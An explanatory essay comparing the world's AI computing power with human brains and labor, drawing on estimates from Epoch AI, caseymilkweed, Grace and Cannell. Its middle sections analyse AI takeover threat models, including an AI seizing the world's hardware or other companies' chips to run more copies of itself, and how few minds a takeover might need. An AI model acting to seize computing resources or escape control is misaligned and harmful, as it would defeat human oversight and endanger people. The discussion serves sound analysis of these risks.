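*Compute as People*, a 2025 blog post by caseymilkweed, used completed tasks to estimate how much computing matches human work. It drew on a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which people and models did the same software tasks. Work that took people about 13 hours cost about $80 when models did it, or roughly $6 for each hour of human labor. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so an hour of expert work took about half an hour on an H100.

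The post put the world's computing power at 4 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024. If used entirely for inference, these chips could do 8 million hours of expert work every hour. The post compared this with about a billion knowledge workers and concluded that the chips could replace only about 1 percent of those workers, even if models could do every white-collar task.

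That percentage is too low by the post's own figures. The chips can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so eight million hours of work every hour equals the output of about 34 million full-time employees, or 3.4 percent of the billion.

The half-hour figure depends on prices, which are a poor guide to how much hardware a task uses. If an H100 cost $3 an hour instead of $12, the same $6 would pay for two hours, and the count would drop from 8 million to 2 million. If half of the $6 were the AI company's profit, the count would double. The count also depends on the choice of tasks. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that the post also cites, agents used about $123 of model time in each eight-hour run, or about $15 an hour, which would lower the count to about 3 million.

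The figure also applies only to tasks that models could already complete reliably. Extending it to all knowledge work assumes that harder tasks would need no more computing per hour of labor, and there was no evidence for that. Models may need many attempts or a much longer chain of reasoning to solve a hard problem.

### Agents on the chips of 2025 to 2027

Epoch AI's newer estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026), starts from forecasts of high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. It converts the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300s and multiplies that by the number of agents each GB300 can run.

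Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the chips could run 30 million to 170 million agents at once on the most capable models, including 30 million to 60 million on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, and those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

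Few agents work nonstop today. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a "digital employee" as a system that can work by itself from a rough instruction for eight hours a day, five days a week. It says current AI assistants spend most of their time waiting for a person's next command. The totals from Li and Bye describe what the hardware could support if there were always another task to do.

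If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will sell about 120 million H100e from 2025 through 2027. At 16-bit precision and the working value, those chips would supply 120 million brain-equivalents, which is within the range for the most capable agents. The match is a coincidence, since neither calculation uses the other's results, and a different model or brain figure would make the two numbers differ.

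Epoch AI's study of a possible compute shortage gives a third way to count. The 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 equal about 8.6 million H100e. The study estimates that Kimi K2.6, running on all of them, could write 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 and 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Dividing these rates by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users would accept, gives the number of copies that could write at once.

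The table scales all these estimates to the 40 million H100e sold by September 2026. It assumes that every H100e can run the same number of systems, which overstates how many systems older chips can run.

| What the estimate counts | Per H100e | In 40 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s and 16-bit precision | 1 | 40 million |
| Hours of expert work done each hour (caseymilkweed) | 2 | 80 million |
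| Agents on the most capable models (Li and Bye) | 0.25 to 1.4 | 10 million to 57 million |
| Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro (Li and Bye) | 16 | 630 million |
| Copies of Kimi K2.6, 128,000-token prompts (Epoch AI) | 1.7 | 66 million |
| Copies of Kimi K2.6, 25,000-token prompts (Epoch AI) | 20 | 800 million |
| Copies of Kimi K2.6, 8,000-token prompts (Epoch AI) | 66 | 2.7 billion |

The highest work-based agent count is about 270 times the lowest, while Carlsmith's brain figures span a much wider 10,000-fold range. Nobody knows which brain figure is right, but most of the differences between the agent counts come from choices that can be stated in advance, such as the model and the length of the text. Once those are fixed, anyone with the hardware can check the count by running the model.

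### More systems from better software

Better software lets the same chips run more AI systems, but it does not change the brain-equivalent count, because the computing stock and the figure per brain stay the same.

Some of the gain comes from using the hardware more efficiently. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, so the rack fetches the weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. Epoch AI estimates that this makes text generation about three times as fast and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

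Another method deliberately uses more arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 compresses the data it stores about the conversation, which roughly triples or quadruples the operations needed to look back over earlier text but greatly reduces the amount of data it has to read. Because reading is the bottleneck, the same rack can serve more users, even though the program is less efficient when measured by operations per token.

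Such improvements arrive quickly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceMAX* describes a benchmark that runs every night on hundreds of chips, because new versions of the software can appear days apart and make older results obsolete. Artificial Analysis found that the best settings for running DeepSeek V4 Pro improved almost daily after its release.

Developers also learn to make smaller models that match the larger ones of a year or two before. Prices give a rough idea of the combined effect. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI put the fall at about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

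Cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of this fall in price. If the performance that a dollar of chips buys rises by 49 percent a year, a 5- to 10-fold fall leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 for everything else, and a 13-fold fall leaves almost 9. Some of the remainder comes from competition cutting profit margins, which doesn't increase the number of systems a chip can run. If the whole remainder came from better software, and the stock of computing capacity also grew 2.6-fold, the number of systems of a fixed ability that the world could run would grow at least ninefold a year, while the brain-equivalent count would grow 2.6-fold.

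*Compute as People* assumed in its forecast that this trend would continue and inference would get ten times cheaper each year, so that the chips could replace 1 percent of knowledge workers in 2025, 10 percent in 2026 and all of them in 2027. Epoch AI's range for the most capable agents on the chips of 2025 to 2027 equals 14 to 70 percent of a billion full-time workers, while the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro equals 800 percent. The 2027 forecast is between the two, but all of these numbers measure hours of work, not its quality.

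The number of the most capable agents may grow much more slowly than the number of agents of a fixed ability, because developers can use an efficiency gain to run a larger model or longer reasoning instead of more copies. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the recent progress on difficult tests required models that cost more to run.

### Speed, reasoning and the task

The number of agents a chip can run also depends on how fast each one has to be, so a count of agents means little without a speed. Artificial Analysis tests DeepSeek V4 Pro at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, and a system can serve more agents at 20 than at 180. Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. By his other figures, that share would be about a million H100e.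 The same hardware would count as a million brain-equivalents at 16-bit precision, a million AI systems or 50 million people's worth of thinking time.

Longer reasoning reduces finished work even when the number of running systems stays the same. At 35 tokens a second, a model that writes a 1,000-token answer straight away takes about half a minute. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it takes ten minutes, so the same chips complete about a twentieth as many answers. The longer text also takes up more memory, so the chips can serve fewer users at once. A GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 has enough memory for about 46,000 conversations of 8,000 tokens, but only about 2,900 conversations of 128,000.

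Even in the same industry, people use very different amounts of AI. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Meta's employees average about a million output tokens a day each, while the daily allowance of some Apple engineers would buy about 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Assuming prompts of 25,000 tokens, the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could supply about 520 million people at Meta's rate, but only about 21 million at the Apple engineers' limit, fewer than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers.

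## Arguments built on the comparison

Grace counted brain-equivalents as part of an argument about AI takeover, asking how much an AI would gain by seizing the world's computers. Cannell has used similar figures to argue that AI could not outgrow humanity in days or weeks. The ratio also appears in an ethical argument that machines could one day matter more than people.

### Seizing the world's hardware

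In a common story of AI takeover, an AI breaks into computers all over the world and uses them to run more of its own software. Grace found the prospect "kind of terrifying", but argued in 2016 that the AI might gain less than the story suggests:

1. An AI that seized all the world's hardware could use it to run more minds.
2. A mind as capable as a person would need about as much computing power as a brain, for which the median published estimate is 10^18 FLOP/s.
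3. At that figure, the world's hardware would run about a hundred or a thousand such minds.
4. The AI would therefore gain about as many minds as a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages, such as Facebook.

Grace thought this would be a serious gain, but not enough to dwarf everything else happening in the world. She chose the brain as a reference point because nobody in 2016 knew how to turn hardware into general intelligence, and the brain at least shows one possible level of efficiency.

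The comparison with Facebook depends heavily on the second premise. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the gain would have been a thousand times larger, even in 2016.

The hardware has also changed. At Grace's median brain figure and 16-bit precision, the 40 million H100e sold by September 2026 match the computing capacity of 40,000 brains. At $300 million a year per 1,000 people, 40,000 people would cost $12 billion a year, so the AI would gain the equivalent of a very large company's workforce. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, it would gain 40 million minds, about 20 times the workforce of Walmart, the world's largest private employer. Grace's conclusion now holds only if matching a brain takes about 10^17 FLOP/s or more.

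An AI might not need to steal anything to get this far. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million. At Grace's median, those chips match the computing power of 1,700 brains, more than her highest estimate for all the world's hardware in 2015. An AI in control of OpenAI's chips could have increased its computing power about ninefold by taking every other AI chip then running.

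A reader of Grace's post objected that the number of minds may matter less than how well they work together. Digital minds could copy the best ways of coordinating from one another, test new ones and quickly spread whatever worked. In a later debate, a critic of such counts argued that SpaceX can build rockets while an equally large group of high-school students cannot, even though the two groups use about the same amount of energy.

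A thousand brain-equivalents could also run as ten minds, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person. Each would do a person's year of thinking in less than four days. The total amount of thinking would be the same as with a thousand minds at human speed, but the ten fast minds would have a large advantage in any task where each step depends on the one before.

These are good reasons not to judge an AI's power by counting brains, but they also make stealing hardware less important. If a thousand fast, well-coordinated minds could defeat humanity, an AI would not need all the world's computers to do it. Grace's argument was about how much stealing hardware adds, and it doesn't imply that an AI with little hardware would be safe.

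### Cannell's case against a fast takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularized the idea that an AI could improve itself from the ability of a single person to that of human civilization within days or hours. Cannell disputes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To improve that much so quickly, an AI would need far more hardware, far more efficient hardware or far more efficient software.
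2. The brain is already near the limits of efficiency for conventional computers, and chips are approaching those limits, so there is little room for a sudden leap.
3. Evolution and AI researchers both arrived at large neural networks, so a vastly better kind of software probably isn't waiting to be found.
4. Chip factories take too long to expand, and the world has too few chips for an AI to seize.
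5. A takeoff within days or weeks is therefore unlikely.

The physics behind the second premise comes from Cannell's earlier essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He treats each signal at a synapse as roughly one multiplication at up to 8-bit precision. The synapse does this with a flow of charged particles that behave partly at random, so it needs about 100,000 of them for 8-bit precision. Cannell calculates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt in total, and that its wiring needs about the same amount. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, within a factor of ten or so of the minimum.

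Yudkowsky had estimated the gap at a factor of about half a million. Cannell replies that a machine doing the brain's 10^14 operations a second on a millionth of the brain's power would have only about one electronvolt of energy for each operation. He thinks that is too little to reliably read a stored value, multiply by it and save the result. He accepts that reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory do better, but expects them to be too large, slow or fragile.

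Critics attacked Cannell's calculation of the energy that wiring needs. It treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to pass a bit to the next. This gives a minimum of about 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules) for moving one bit one millimetre. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a writer called DaemonicSigil, disputed the efficiency claim, and a prize contest then invited others to check it.

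*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) describes the results. One entrant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. Byrnes, one of the winners, argued that the tile model is wrong because the voltage rises almost simultaneously along a short wire, so no part of the wire has to copy a bit from another. The contest's organizer, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more skeptical and judged the tile model "likely invalid".

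A thick cable shows that 10 femtojoules is not a limit set by physics, but it does not prove that the tiny wires on a chip could be equally efficient. Those wires typically use 10 to 100 femtojoules, for practical engineering reasons. This criticism does not undermine Cannell's limits on the number of AI systems, because he bases them on how much power real chips use and how many chips factories make.

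### How many minds the world could power

In 2022 Cannell estimated that a human-level system would need about 1 kilowatt. By his figures, one GPU could do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Together, a thousand GPUs could hold the network and do enough arithmetic to run a thousand copies of it at once. They would use about a megawatt in total, or a kilowatt per copy.

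In a later exchange, Cannell used a much less favorable figure of 20 kilowatts. Byrnes had suggested a machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain, to argue that even this would be cheap to run. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, so running such machines on all of it would support only 250 million:

5 × 10^12 watts ÷ (2 × 10^4 watts per system) = 2.5 × 10^8 systems

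The limit depends heavily on how much power each system needs. Today's 40 million H100e need about 50 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, or 1.25 kilowatts each. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and 16-bit precision, one brain-equivalent also needs 1.25 kilowatts.

| Kind of system | Power for each | Number that 5 terawatts could run |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand times a brain's 20 watts | 20 kilowatts | 250 million |
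| Most capable AI agents, using Li and Bye's estimates | 0.9 to 5 kilowatts | 1 billion to 5.6 billion |
| One brain-equivalent on the chips of 2026 | 1.25 kilowatts | 4 billion |
| Cannell's 2022 estimate | 1 kilowatt | 5 billion |
| Future chips as efficient as a brain | 10 watts | 500 billion |

The limit of 250 million brain-equivalents looks too low for the systems that exist now. It would be too high if a brain needed 10^17 FLOP/s, because each brain-equivalent would then use 125 kilowatts and the limit would be 40 million. These totals assume that all electricity goes to computing, so the practical limits are much lower until the world builds more power plants.

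### How the chip figures aged

Cannell considered chips a tighter limit than electricity. In April 2023 he estimated that Nvidia made a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year, based on its revenue of $27 billion and a price of about $27,000 per chip. He put the world's total at less than a million. A year earlier he had estimated that Nvidia's 2021 output had the computing power of 5 million brains, but that figure included gaming cards, which he later left out because they have too little memory for most AI work.

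The estimate of yearly production was probably low even then. Epoch AI lists about 770,000 Nvidia AI chips sold in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023 and at least 3.8 million in 2024. Cannell's total was more accurate, since Nvidia's installed chips had the computing power of about 860,000 H100s at the end of 2022. But by September 2026, companies had sold chips with the computing power of 40 million H100s.

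Cannell used the total to work out how far an AI could improve itself in a week if it seized every high-end GPU. He assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 operations, and that each further level of capability takes ten times as many as the one before. The table shows the same calculation for both stocks, assuming every chip runs at its full 16-bit speed.

| Operations to train a human-level AI | Levels gained in a week with 1 million H100s | Levels gained in a week with 40 million H100e |
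|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0 | 2 |
| 10^24 | 2 | 4 |

Cannell gives "perhaps 3" levels for the case with 1 million GPUs and 10^24 operations, but by his own assumptions the third would not be finished until about the thirteenth day. The newer numbers weaken his conclusion but don't overturn it, because each level takes ten times as much computation as the last, so a stock 40 times as large adds only two levels.

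Cannell also thought an AI would struggle to get so many chips. He estimated that renting all the flagship GPUs would cost about $20 million a day, and that only about a tenth were available to rent. The AI would also have to train a single model across data centers around the world. If it could not do so efficiently, Cannell expected the useful computing power to be 10 to 100 times smaller.

The most outdated part of the argument is the need to spread training around the world. The Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee has about 1.5 million H100e, more than Cannell's total for the whole world in 2023, so an AI could now find that much hardware in one place.

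Cannell expected his numbers to go out of date. He also argued that each year without a sudden takeoff makes a later one harder, because people with better AI are harder to outcompete.

### What the limits leave open

Critics made three main replies to Cannell. One was that an AI could take over with far fewer minds than he assumed. He supposed that an AI able to destroy humanity would need the computing power of 10 billion brains. At 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts per brain, that would take 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, which won't be possible any time soon. A critic answered that 10 million simulated people would probably be enough, because most human brains are busy driving, stacking shelves or relaxing at any given time. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 10 million minds would need only a quarter of the AI chips sold by September 2026.

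Byrnes thought that even 5,000 brains would be enough, noting that Hitler and Stalin each had only one. This example is weaker than it sounds because both men relied on the brains of millions of followers for most of the work. An AI with few minds of its own would also need to recruit people or be far more capable than any dictator.

Cannell replied that he was disputing the idea that an AI could quickly become more intelligent than all of humanity combined, not estimating the least intelligence needed to take over the world, which would probably be lower. His limits therefore count against such a rapid rise, but are much weaker evidence about whether AI could take over.

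Another reply was that efficiency per watt is the wrong test. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* compared brains to birds, which fly a long way on few calories. A plane uses far more energy, but its fuel is cheap and it crosses the Atlantic much faster. Likewise, a 20-kilowatt AI would use about $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the minimum wage in rich countries.

The brain's efficiency also looks less impressive when the energy used to supply its food is included. One critic estimates that the US food system uses about 500 gigawatts, not counting sunlight. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per person, slightly more than an H100e uses in a data center, although much of the energy for food is fuel rather than electricity.

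Cannell largely accepted the point about cost. He estimated that power and cooling for a 1-kilowatt system would cost about $2,000 a year, and agreed that energy would probably not tightly constrain the first human-level systems. He still expected the world's power supply to limit how many could run, because it cannot be expanded quickly.

Critics could also argue that chip supply responds to demand, and the record since 2023 supports them. Additions rose from about 0.3 million H100e in 2022 to 14 million in 2025. But this took three years and a very large increase in spending, and the computing power sold each quarter still takes about nine months to double. Chip supply therefore limits growth within a few weeks but is only a weak limit over several years.

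Better software could get around both limits. One commenter on Cannell's 2023 essay expected AI researchers, human and artificial, to make AI 10 to 1,000 times better through software within 6 to 12 months, before new hardware became necessary. Cannell argues against this mostly indirectly, inferring from the success of neural networks that nothing much better exists. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen rapidly, mostly for reasons other than cheaper chips. This steady progress over years shows that large software gains are possible, but not that they could happen within days.

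### Computing power and moral weight

The ethical argument starts from the idea that computing power can serve as a rough measure of welfare, meaning how well or badly a being's life goes:

1. The amount of welfare a mind can have is roughly proportional to the computing power it uses.
2. Programs running on computer chips can be sentient, or able to feel pleasure and pain.
3. The world's computers will eventually have more computing power than all human brains.
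4. Machines could therefore come to have more welfare at stake than humanity.

If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s and recent growth continues, the third premise will become true in 2032 or 2033. The date is uncertain, but the first two premises are much more controversial.

Philosophers disagree about whether a program can be sentient. Functionalists think sentience depends on how a mind's parts interact, so the right program could have feelings whether it ran on neurons or chips. Others think feelings depend on biology. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, argue that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever software they run. If the theory is right, more chips of the same kind would add very little consciousness to the world's total.

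Even if functionalism is true, only some programs would be sentient. A chip that forecasts the weather uses as many FLOP/s as one that runs a digital mind, and an idle chip runs no program. If a tenth of the 40 million H100e ran sentient programs, those chips would count as 4 million brains at the working value, or 0.05 percent of humanity.

FLOP/s is most plausible as a measure of moral weight when the minds being compared are alike. Running two copies of a program takes twice the computing power of running one, and may create two beings with feelings. Running one copy twice as fast also takes twice the computing power, and may create one being that experiences twice as much in an hour. Doubling the moral weight seems reasonable in both cases, although some philosophers doubt that an exact copy adds any new experience.

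The measure gives strange results when used to compare different kinds of minds. If a programmer found a way to run a digital mind with a tenth of the operations, without changing anything it thinks or feels, the mind's moral weight would fall by 90 percent. Byrnes and Cannell's estimates for running a brain on a graphics card differ by a factor of 1,000, depending on how the program works, so two programs that do the same job could have very different moral weights.

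Comparisons between animals have a similar problem. *Brain Efficiency* lists about 250 billion neurons for an elephant and about 80 billion for a human, which would make an elephant worth three people. In the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with complex thought, the elephant has 6 billion and the human 20 billion, which reverses the order. A pilot whale has about 37 billion there, nearly twice as many as a human. Few people would accept any of these ratios as a guide to whose life matters more, even though these comparisons, unlike those with computers, count the same kind of thing on both sides.

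Someone who accepts these problems could still argue that a rough measure is good enough because computing power could become so large. If the stock grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach 100 times the human total about six years after parity. By this measure, machines would then outweigh people even if only one chip in 50 ran a sentient program. If a brain is equated with 10^15 FLOP/s, however, reaching that hundredfold lead would require investing about $800 trillion a year, about seven times the world's present output. At 10^13 FLOP/s, it would take about a third of present output.
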